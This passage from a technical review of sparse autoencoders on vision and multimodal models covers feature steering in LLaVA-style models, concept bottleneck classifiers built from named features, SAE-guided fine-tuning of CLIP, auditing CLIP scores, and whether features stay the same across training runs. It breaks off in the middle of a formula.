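The features respond to words, so they are easy to name. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and labelled each feature with the words that activated it most. A "dog" feature fires on photographs, logos and the printed word. A "British" feature fires on currency, buildings and food, and its top words are mostly city names. Across copies of the model saved during training, a feature's meaning can change completely. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

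To test steering, Qin and colleagues connected Sparse+ to the language model Llama 3.1 8B through a new adapter. The user types a word, and the text encoder shows which features to change, so nobody has to search through galleries. On 50,000 ImageNet images, they set the correct label's top features to zero and raised those of another, randomly chosen label. The answers shifted from the first label towards the second. Stronger edits to more features corrupted the output, which they detected by looking for abnormally long answers, so they settled on a strength of 2.0 for one or two features. An answer of normal length can still be wrong, so checking for long answers misses other side effects.

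Sparse CLIP is a new model trained from scratch, so its features don't explain the CLIP encoder inside the existing LLaVA. Explaining that encoder still requires an SAE.

### Using a language model's own features for pictures

An SAE can also go after the adapter, inside the language model. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained one in a layer of LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. When they clamped a feature for canoes and kayaks to a high value, a story about Alice and Bob turned into one about paddling on calm water.

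Training such dictionaries is expensive. Google's Gemma Scope took about 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, by the account of Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method, VISTA, therefore reuses dictionaries that others trained on text and whose features already have labels. The image encoder and the language model stay frozen, and VISTA trains only the adapter between them. In addition to the usual loss for predicting the right answer, the adapter has to minimise

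$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\big\|_2^2,$$

where $e^l$ is a picture token at layer l of the language model, $\mathrm{SAE}_l$ is the text dictionary for that layer and M is the set of layers used. The adapter thus learns to produce picture tokens that the text dictionary can reconstruct.

Kravets and colleagues check the result with a match rate. At each layer, they take the three text features that the picture activates most and show their labels to a language model along with the picture. The layer counts as a match if at least one label describes something visible. With DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the extra loss roughly tripled the match rate on average. Without the extra loss, matches became more common in Gemma's later layers but stayed rare throughout Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it raised Llama's match rates to levels similar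 to Gemma's.

Requiring only one of three labels to match is lenient, because a vague label, such as one about outdoor scenes, would fit many pictures. Testing the labels against a different picture would show how many matches are due to chance.

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the adapter put each concept in the right place by checking how often the token that most activated an object's feature lay within the object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B, it did in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (another encoder trained without captions) and only 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP's late patch tokens carry much information about the whole image, as the outlier tokens studied by Ro and colleagues also suggest, so a "cat" feature may fire on a patch of wall.

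VISTA removes an object by subtracting a text feature's direction from the patches that cover it, and replaces an object by adding the direction of another. Kravets and colleagues tried both on 100 COCO pictures, along with the method of Pach and colleagues and a version of PatchSAE that they adapted for steering. A language model judged whether each edit worked and whether the new description contained details that weren't in the picture. Each cell gives the number of successes without invented details, successes with invented details, and failures.

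| Method | Image encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues, all patches | CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches | CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| VISTA without the extra loss | DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

The first row gives the missing measurement of side effects. The method of Pach and colleagues removed the object in 95 of 100 pictures, but in 84 of them the description also gained invented details. Clamping a feature on every token apparently affects much more than the one object, even though the knives and the laptop disappeared neatly.

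This baseline may be weaker than it should be, because Kravets and colleagues describe its SAE as trained on global CLIP tokens, whereas Pach and colleagues used patch tokens for steering.

VISTA with DINOv2 is clearly the best of the five, but the comparison changes both the method and the encoder. With CLIP, VISTA fails more often than either of the older methods. A fair comparison would include an SAE trained on DINOv2's patch tokens, which the table lacks. The extra loss matters, because the same procedure with DINOv2 almost always fails without it.

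Even with VISTA, the model invents details in about half of the removals. When Kravets and colleagues subtracted "cat" from a picture of a cat on a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf on the couch. They explain that subtraction leaves a gap in the image tokens, which the language model fills with something plausible. Replacement gives the model something definite to describe, which may be why it has more clean successes.

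Text features also cover concepts without a fixed appearance. Raising a danger feature on the patches showing a dog changed the answer to "Is the dog safe to approach?" from yes to no. But a visual detail that people rarely write about may have no text feature, and VISTA can then only describe it with a broader one.

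## Classifiers built from named features

A classifier on top of CLIP usually takes the raw image vector as input, so nobody can see why it chose a class. A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, then chooses a class from those scores alone. Users can see which concepts produced a decision and delete the ones that should not count.

The earliest of these models needed training pictures that people had labelled with concepts. Later versions asked a language model such as GPT-3 which concepts distinguish the classes, and used CLIP to score pictures for them. This avoids the labelling, but the language model may suggest concepts that photographs don't show, such as the taste of a food, or that CLIP can't detect. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) instead trained an SAE to find concepts that CLIP already represents, then named them.

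### Discover, name, classify

Rao's group trained the SAE on CLIP's final image vectors for CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. Most of their tests of the feature names use a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer. The SAE for that version has 8,192 features for an image vector of 1,024 numbers. They also report accuracy for CLIP versions with ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 encoders.

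The naming step needs no images. If $d_j$ is the direction of feature j and T(v) the text vector of a word v, the feature's name is

$$\mathrm{name}(j)=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\ \cos\big(d_j,\,T(v)\big),$$

where $\mathcal V$ holds the 20,000 most common English words. The printed formula has "arg min", which would pick the worst-fitting word, but the text describes the highest similarity. If feature j were the only active one, this SAE would output a multiple of $d_j$. The closest word is therefore the one CLIP would match to a picture that contained nothing but that concept. Fry got nothing usable from a similar comparison, but his features came from the residual stream, which CLIP's training does not align with text directly.

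For each new dataset, Rao and colleagues then train a linear classifier on the feature activations $z_j$. The score of class c is

$$\sum_j \omega_{cj}\,z_j ,$$

and training minimises the usual classification loss plus $\lambda\|\omega\|_1$, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The dictionary and the names stay the same for every dataset, and only the weights ω are new.

### One decision worked by hand

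Suppose a classifier has to separate landbirds from waterbirds, and the picture shows a crow on a beach. The numbers here are invented.

| Feature | Activation | Weight for landbird | Contribution | Weight for waterbird | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| gull | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| beach | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Total | | | 1.20 | | 1.55 |

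The classifier predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 59%, and the table shows that the "beach" feature causes this error. If we set the weight of "beach" to zero, the waterbird score drops to 0.20 and the classifier predicts "landbird" with a probability of 73%.

Removing a feature from the classifier changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution, because the score is a sum. When researchers switch a feature off inside CLIP, the effect can be harder to predict because later layers may respond to the change.

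The edit can also introduce errors. A distant gull on the same beach might activate "gull" at only 0.15 and "crow" at 0.2. With the beach feature, the classifier correctly scores gull above crow, 1.65 to 0.40. Removing the feature lowers the gull score to 0.30, so the classifier picks crow.

### Accuracy against ordinary probes

These classifiers are usually compared with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors. The table gives accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16. LF-CBM, LaBo and CDM are earlier bottleneck models whose concepts were chosen for each dataset. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

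| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.6% | 41.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| LF-CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| LaBo | 78.9% | – | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| CDM | 79.3% | 52.6% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |

Discover-then-Name came within one percentage point of the linear probe on all four datasets and beat the older bottlenecks. Its lead was less consistent on other encoders. LaBo was better on both CIFAR datasets with ResNet-50 and on ImageNet with ViT-L/14 (84.0% against 83.6%). Choosing a separate SAE for each dataset gained at most 1.7 points, so one general dictionary works nearly as well for these tasks.

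These accuracies may overstate how well a readable classifier performs. Rao and colleagues tried weight penalties of 0, 0.1 and 1 and kept whichever classifier was most accurate on held-out pictures, so some classifiers in the table may have no penalty and may spread each decision over many features. In a separate test, they counted how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of a class's score, and found that classifiers that need only a few concepts per decision lost little accuracy.

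### Do the names fit?

Accuracy can't answer this, because the classifier never uses the names. Shuffling all 8,192 of them would leave every prediction unchanged.

To check the names, Rao and colleagues surveyed 22 internally recruited participants. The survey covered 15 SAE features and nine coordinates of CLIP's own image vector, which they named with CLIP-Dissect. For each, participants saw 12 top images from three datasets and rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. SAE features got better ratings on both questions. Ratings were lower for features whose directions were less similar to their names, and were poor for the low-similarity group, the bottom 2,000 of the dictionary's 8,192 features. The survey sampled only five features from that group.

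A second test used SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs labelled by people with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues named the features from these attributes, merged features with the same name and dropped features that fitted their name badly. They then compared each picture's predicted and true attributes using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The features scored 18.3%. An earlier bottleneck method had scored 15.7% in a similar test, but comparing each picture directly with the text of each attribute scored 22.0%. Anyone who already has a list of concepts may therefore do better without the SAE.

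Some names are wrong because the vocabulary lacks the right word or phrase. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao's group added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each feature got the right one. When they instead removed the word "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. A longer word list would fix some of these cases, but the naming rule always returns a word, even for a feature with no clear meaning.

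The explanations of single pictures are mostly sensible. For pictures of junkyards, the top concepts included "corrosion" and "abandoned", followed by "car" or "tractor" depending on the picture. But in one picture "toaster" also contributed to the junkyard score, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the corroded surface. A reader who saw only the concept names would conclude that the classifier had detected a toaster.

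### Editing the bird classifier

Rao and colleagues tested edits on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every landbird in the training set is on land and every waterbird is on water. They kept only the five largest weights for each class. The features for landbirds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and those for waterbirds were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They sorted these features by hand into bird concepts and others, then removed one group or the other.

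| Pictures | Before the edit | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy by about 14 points in the worst group. The two groups whose backgrounds match the training data lost almost two points each, probably because of cases like the distant gull. Without the bird concepts, accuracy on the mismatched groups fell well below the 50% expected from random guessing, because the remaining features mostly describe the background and point to the wrong answer.

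Joseph and colleagues switched off features inside CLIP, and their best result on Waterbirds was also a gain of about 14 points, though from a much lower starting point and with a different encoder. Their method needs training pictures with and without the unwanted cue, whereas the edit here only required someone to read ten words.

The experiment is an encouraging but coarse test of the names. The bird concepts clearly carry information about birds as a group, but the result doesn't show that each name is right. It is unclear from the name "clic" what that feature does, and "landing" could be a feature for birds touching down on water, which would be legitimate evidence.

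The group also found that the dictionary lacked fine-grained concepts such as the bird body parts labeled in CUB. They attribute this to the size and content of CC3M and suggest training a much larger SAE on far more images.

### Names from a multimodal model

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, January 2026) takes feature names from images instead of word vectors. It also starts with an SAE on CLIP's image vectors, then collects the images that activate each feature most strongly. A language model that accepts images (Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters) describes what in each image helps to identify its class. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases, such as "purple-colored flowers", and scores them. The method discards phrases that score low because they describe the background, describe something that isn't visible or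 do not separate classes.

It then adds phrases one at a time, choosing the one whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors. It excludes phrases that only repeat a combination of earlier ones.

From here on, the SAE is no longer involved. The method writes each image vector as a sum of a few phrase vectors $c_j$ with coefficients $w_j$, using a form of matching pursuit, and drops whatever the phrases can't reconstruct. If $W_k$ is the weight vector of class k and $b_k$ a constant, the class score is

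$$\sum_j w_j\,(W_k\cdot c_j)+b_k .$$

Each phrase still makes one contribution, which a user can read. Unlike Discover-then-Name, this classifier uses the vector of the phrase itself, even if the phrase describes its SAE feature badly. A bad description therefore can't create the same mismatch between the name and the evidence.

The table shows accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14 on five of 11 datasets, and the average over all of them.

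| Model | ImageNet | Aircraft | CUB (birds) | DTD (textures) | HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.90% | 64.03% | 84.54% | 81.68% | 83.18% | 87.38% |
| LaBo | 83.97% | 61.42% | 81.90% | 77.30% | 81.39% | 85.72% |
| Gong and colleagues | 84.48% | 62.95% | 84.80% | 81.44% | 81.39% | 86.97% |

The average is only 0.41 points below the linear probe. Gong and colleagues compared their model directly with Discover-then-Name on three datasets, using the ResNet-50 encoder. Their model averaged 76.88%, and Discover-then-Name averaged 74.49%. Most of that gap comes from the bird dataset, where Discover-then-Name reached 68.38% and a linear probe 72.14%, as expected from a dictionary without bird parts.

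The model can also classify without labelled pictures by using the text vectors of the class names as the weights $W_k$. Its accuracy stays within 0.3 points of plain CLIP on every dataset, so the phrases must preserve nearly everything in the image vector that matters for these classes. But this high accuracy is weak evidence that the phrases are good explanations, because a good enough reconstruction would have about the same accuracy as CLIP whatever phrases it used.

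In a survey, 39 volunteers rated explanations for pictures from five datasets on whether they were visible, described the picture and had a causal link to the class. The full method scored better than a version without the scoring step and concepts from a language model that had seen no pictures. But some published examples are strange. The top phrase for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog, is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". This may be because matching pursuit chooses phrases that together add up to the right vector, so a single phrase need not be true of the picture.

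### Do sparse features cope with unfamiliar pictures?

A classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts might generalise better than one that uses every detail of a dense vector. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two linear classifiers on ImageNet. One took the encoder's dense vector as input, and the other took the activations of an SAE with eight times as many features. The paper evaluated both on four test sets with ImageNet classes but different pictures: new photographs (V2), pencil sketches, natural photographs selected to be hard (A), and renditions such as paintings and sculptures (R). The last column is the average over these four sets.

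| Encoder | Input | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | dense | 83.23% | 75.00% | 62.18% | 58.19% | 75.15% | 67.6% |
| | SAE | 83.84% | 75.46% | 63.38% | 61.83% | 66.31% | 66.7% |
| CLIP | dense | 79.67% | 70.16% | 53.50% | 42.07% | 57.54% | 55.8% |
| | SAE | 81.85% | 72.54% | 53.83% | 39.56% | 55.77% | 55.4% |
| ResNet | dense | 80.14% | 68.61% | 28.75% | 5.00% | 27.34% | 32.4% |
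| | SAE | 78.28% | 66.38% | 25.37% | 2.61% | 23.21% | 29.4% |

Averaged over the four shifted sets, all three encoders do slightly worse with the SAE, so the table doesn't support the abstract's claim that SAE features "improve out-of-distribution generalization" as a general statement. The SAE helps DINOv2 and CLIP on ImageNet itself, on the new photographs and on sketches. It hurts both on renditions, by almost nine points for DINOv2, and also hurts CLIP on the hard photographs. The ResNet does worse with the SAE on every set.

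The gains could also shrink with better baselines, because Olson and colleagues trained all classifiers with the same settings and acknowledge that extensive tuning might raise the dense scores. However, an SAE without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the dense vector, so the gains don't come simply from giving the classifier more inputs. Overall, a classifier can switch to sparse features with little loss in performance on ordinary photographs, but the losses may be larger on unusual styles.

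The same experiments provide a way to describe the features of DINOv2, which has no text encoder to name them. ImageNet's classes belong to a tree of concepts, so one can find the smallest branch containing every class on which a feature fires, then compute the share of that branch's classes the feature covers. A feature that fires on three of a branch's four classes has a coverage of 0.75. Among 491,520 SAE features from all 40 layers, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of as many random directions and none of DINOv2's neurons. Layer 36 alone had 90 such features that covered several classes, including groups for sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships. These features are a tiny share of the dictionary, but they can be named using human categories, without another neural network.

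### Protecting features while fine-tuning CLIP

All these classifiers leave CLIP unchanged. Fine-tuning, which also trains the encoder, usually raises accuracy on the target task but lowers it on unfamiliar images. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (May 2026), Morelli, Uselis and colleagues use an SAE to limit this drop.

They first trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, 16 of them active per image, on the image vectors of the original CLIP ViT-B/16. After CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way, the SAE reconstructed its vectors for the same images worse than the average vector would have, and only 19% of the active features were the same as before. By contrast, Lim and colleagues found that most features remained when they adapted CLIP with MaPLe, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged.

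The paper overstates the change by describing it as an erasure of about 80% of the concepts. If the whole space has shifted, an old concept may now have a different direction that the old dictionary can't detect.

The method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the usual loss. Let $r^0$ be the vector that the original CLIP computes for an image, $r$ the vector from the model in training, and $s^0$ and $s$ their SAE activations. The first penalty,

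$$\big\|(r-r^0)-W_{dec}^\top(s-s^0)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

is small when the dictionary can account for the whole change in the vector. The other penalises features that were inactive for this image in the original model:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0}|s_k| ,$$

where p is the number of features. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen or weaken the features that an image already had, but pays for adding new ones. In one example, the original CLIP took a pirate ship for a schooner, and its strongest feature was the one for schooners, ahead of one for pirate ships. After SAE-FT, the order was reversed and the model got the class right. The SAE is needed only during training, and adds about 5% to the total compute time on ImageNet.

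The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT (which averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning), and a plain L2 penalty on the change in the vector, $\|r-r^0\|_2^2$. The four shifted sets are the ones Olson and colleagues used.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of shifted sets | Features in common with original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
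| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 43% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

SAE-FT scores more than five points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar pictures, but the L2 penalty, which needs no SAE, achieves nearly the same gain. Morelli and colleagues call the difference between the two marginal. The gap was clearer on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs on which the original CLIP does badly. On shifted data there, SAE-FT had an F1 score of 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6 over three runs), compared with 34.7 for the L2 penalty. They attribute this gap to difficult tasks needing larger changes, which the L2 penalty discourages in every direction.

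SAE-FT is also sensitive to the SAE's settings. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell to 60.7% with 32 active features instead of 16, and to about 62% with a dictionary half or twice as large, well below the accuracy with the L2 penalty. The penalties were not retuned for these variants, so retuning may recover part of the loss. For accuracy alone, the L2 penalty is the simpler choice, but SAE-FT lets one list which features gained or lost weight after fine-tuning.

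### Auditing CLIP's own scores

SAE features can be used to explain the decisions of a classifier trained on them, but not those of the original CLIP. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to Discover-then-Name and instead traces CLIP's own image-text scores back to features.

If y is the score and $a_j$ the activation of feature j, the contribution of the feature is the drop in y when $a_j$ becomes zero. Computing this separately for every feature would be slow, so they estimate all contributions at once from the gradient:

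$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

For features whose directions $v_j$ have length one, and ignoring a rescaling step inside CLIP, this works out to

$$R_j=\frac{a_j}{\|x\|}\Big(\cos(v_j,t)-y\,\cos(v_j,x)\Big),$$

where x is the image vector and t the text vector. The second term is there because CLIP divides by the length of the image vector. Suppose $a_j/\|x\|$ is 0.5, the score y is 0.25, and the feature's direction has a similarity of 0.6 to the image. If its similarity to the text is 0.30, its contribution is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.15), or 0.075. If its similarity to the text is only 0.10, the contribution is −0.025. So a feature can lower the score even though it points slightly towards the text, because it pulls the image vector away from directions that fit better.

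To check these estimates, Dreyer and colleagues switched off features in order of their estimated contribution. The score fell faster than when they ranked features by activation alone or by similarity to the text alone.

For the audit, they trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the last-layer CLS tokens of several CLIP models. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each feature usually contributes on correct pictures. They then looked at pictures of other things that nevertheless scored high for the class, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual value. People inspected the flagged features and found over 220 failures of four kinds:

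- Words with two meanings. The class "crane", meant as the bird, also gets high scores from machines.
- Compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may fit only part of the name.
- Written text in the picture.
- Visual cues that merely tend to occur with the class.

On the flagged pictures, CLIP's text-based classification did worse than linear classifiers trained on the image vectors for double meanings, compound nouns and written text, but better for misleading visual cues. The worse results are partly due to the search, which looked for pictures on which the text-based scores fail. Larger CLIP models did better. Templates such as "an image of…" helped more with written text than with double meanings.

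One group trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the vectors of a CLIP model for skin images. Two of the classifier's most influential features responded to a red or pink hue in the background, which counted as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on all other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

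This classifier takes dense vectors as input, so it has no single weight for redness that could be set to zero. Dreyer and colleagues retrained it on vectors with random amounts of the red direction added, which made it rely less on red. After retraining, adding red lowered its performance on melanomas by about five points, compared with about 21 before.

### When the name is wrong

A classifier with wrongly named features looks readable, so its users may trust false explanations, whereas people know they can't read a classifier built on raw vectors. In the worked example, suppose the feature named "beach" actually responds to long-legged birds standing on sand. Users would think the classifier was relying on the background when it was relying on the bird, and anyone who deleted "beach" to fix this would make the classifier worse.

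A name can also fit a feature's top images and still mislead. In Discover-then-Name, the feature "plane" contributed to the class "airport terminal". The paper cites this as an example of a feature firing on things that usually accompany its concept, a behavior inherited from CLIP. Someone who reads "plane" in the explanation would assume that the image contains a plane.

When a second model supplies the names, their quality depends on that model. Gong's group note that general-purpose models may describe skin tumours poorly, and their method did no better than LaBo on that dataset. Dreyer's group name features by comparing their top images with words in another CLIP model, which may share the confusions the group are looking for. Their rule usefully subtracts the similarity to an empty text, so a label scores below zero when it fits worse than no label, and such a feature can stay unnamed.

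A classifier could use only features whose names pass a test, such as Klotz and colleagues' comparison with annotated and edited pictures. It would probably lose some accuracy, because a quarter or more of the dictionary might fail the test. The loss would at least show how much of the original accuracy depended on features that nobody could name.

A feature's name may be correct and still omit details needed to judge how a classifier uses it. After the retraining, one of the red-hue features in the melanoma classifier went from counting as evidence against melanoma to counting as evidence for it. That is medically reasonable if the red is in the lesion but wrong if it is in the surrounding skin, and the name "red" fits both.

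## Whether different runs and different models find the same features

If a classifier's "beach" feature is part of what the image encoder computes, a second SAE trained on the same activations should contain it too. But SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different dictionaries. A feature that appears in only one run may come from just one of many ways to divide up the activations.

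### Matching two dictionaries

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 4,051 in another. Researchers therefore pair every feature of one run with exactly one feature of the other. If $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are the directions in the two dictionaries, they choose the pairing π with the highest average cosine similarity:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

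The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing. Suppose each run has three features, with these similarities:

| | Second run, X | Second run, Y | Second run, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| First run, B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First run, C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Features A and B are both closest to X, but only one can be matched to it. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for an average similarity of 0.62. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 0.77, so the algorithm uses the second pairing. Taking each feature's nearest neighbour would give 0.82, but would count X twice and ignore Y.

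### Two runs on a language model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the small language model Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired features between the two SAEs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder vector. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. For comparison, the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 to a given feature.

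By this definition, the two runs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The overlap in features fell with wider dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and a ReLU activation.

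Some features without a partner still have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. The closest available partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. But Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, and most features without a partner had low or average interpretability scores.

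The amount of training data also affects whether SAEs find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million was already close to that of the full run, so a good R² is little evidence that another run would find the same features. This is a concern for dictionaries like Fry's, which learn from only one CLS token per ImageNet image.

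Two runs can also learn different features that together span the same subspace. For example, if a concept fills a plane, one run might cover it with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared even though both sets span the same plane.

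Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in SAEs across many seeds and settings. Stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features matter little individually, but the low-dimensional subspaces they lie in recur across runs. So when a feature from one run has no counterpart in another, the second run may have divided the same subspace differently.

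### Two runs on DINOv2 and the archetypal SAE

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (*Archetypal SAE*, 2025) found the same instability in image encoders. They trained each type of dictionary four times on the same images, changing only the random seed, and measured stability as the average similarity of paired features. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features, of which 90% are zero on a typical token.

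| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The two variants of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are stable but reconstruct much less.

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as preliminary evidence that half the concepts survive a rerun and the other half are new. But stability is an average, and it would be the same if every feature had moved by about 57°, so it doesn't show how many features survive. They also report that the second most important TopK feature for the class "rabbit" in one run had no good match in another, where the highest similarity was 0.58.

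One proposed remedy for disagreement between runs is to make every dictionary direction a weighted average of cluster centres, as in the 32,000-feature dictionary for DINOv2. The dictionary is $D = WC$, where C holds the fixed centres and W holds the weights. Training changes only W, so a feature can't point in a direction outside the range of the data.

The constraint has a cost in reconstruction because cluster centres are averages and leave out the extremes of the data. If all the centres in a plane point at angles between 30° and 60°, no non-negative mixture of them can reproduce a token at 20°. Fel and colleagues therefore allow each direction a small correction:

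$$D = WC+\Lambda,\qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2\le\delta .$$

This relaxed version explains 0.2 points less variance than the ordinary TopK SAE, and its stability is 0.93 instead of 0.54.

They also tested whether the dictionaries recover known concepts, using 12 sets of 2,000 collages. Each collage showed four objects from a fixed list of 9 to 20, and each dictionary had exactly one feature per object on the list. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single feature detected its presence. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE reached 81%, the relaxed archetypal SAE 94% and the strict one 95%. Answering "absent" every time would be right in 56% to 80% of cases, depending on the length of the list, so the TopK result is worse than it looks. The dictionaries are tiny, but both archetypal SAEs do clearly better than the TopK SAE on a test that measures something other than stability.

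### How much of the stability comes from the starting point

The stability result is in doubt because, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes*, the archetypal runs all begin with the same dictionary. The clustering gives every run the same centres, and W starts as the identity matrix, so each feature starts at a cluster centre. Two runs therefore have a similarity of 1 before training begins, and a high similarity at the end may only mean that the features haven't moved far. The TopK runs in the comparison start from different random directions.

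Brzozowski and Chung tested this on Pythia-160M by measuring the distance between two runs during training. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest match in the other run, averaged over the dictionary.

| Method | Starting directions | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | different in each run | about 0.17 |
| Archetypal TopK | different in each run | about 0.35 |
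| Archetypal TopK | same in each run | 0 |

With different starting points, the archetypal runs converged more slowly than the ordinary ones, so in this experiment the constraint did not help.

Brzozowski and Chung also object to the similarity measure. If the activations have a large average, all the cluster centres point roughly towards it and look alike. The mean similarity between DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.30, and it dropped to zero after they subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

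The convergence curves come from a language model, so they don't show how large the effect is on DINOv2. But the DINOv2 runs also share a starting point, so the 0.93 is not evidence that independent runs find the same features. The same doubt applies to the stability of the 32,000-feature dictionary. A fixed starting point still helps anyone who wants to retrain a dictionary without having to name every feature again.

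### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can point in the same direction but respond to different patches, because the encoder vectors determine when a feature fires. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares what matched features do inside DINOv2 and SigLIP.

Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, which varied the encoder, the layer and the dictionary size. For each sampled feature, Li removed its contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. Li then did the same with the feature's partner from another run. If δ and δ′ are the two changes, the error is

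$$\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

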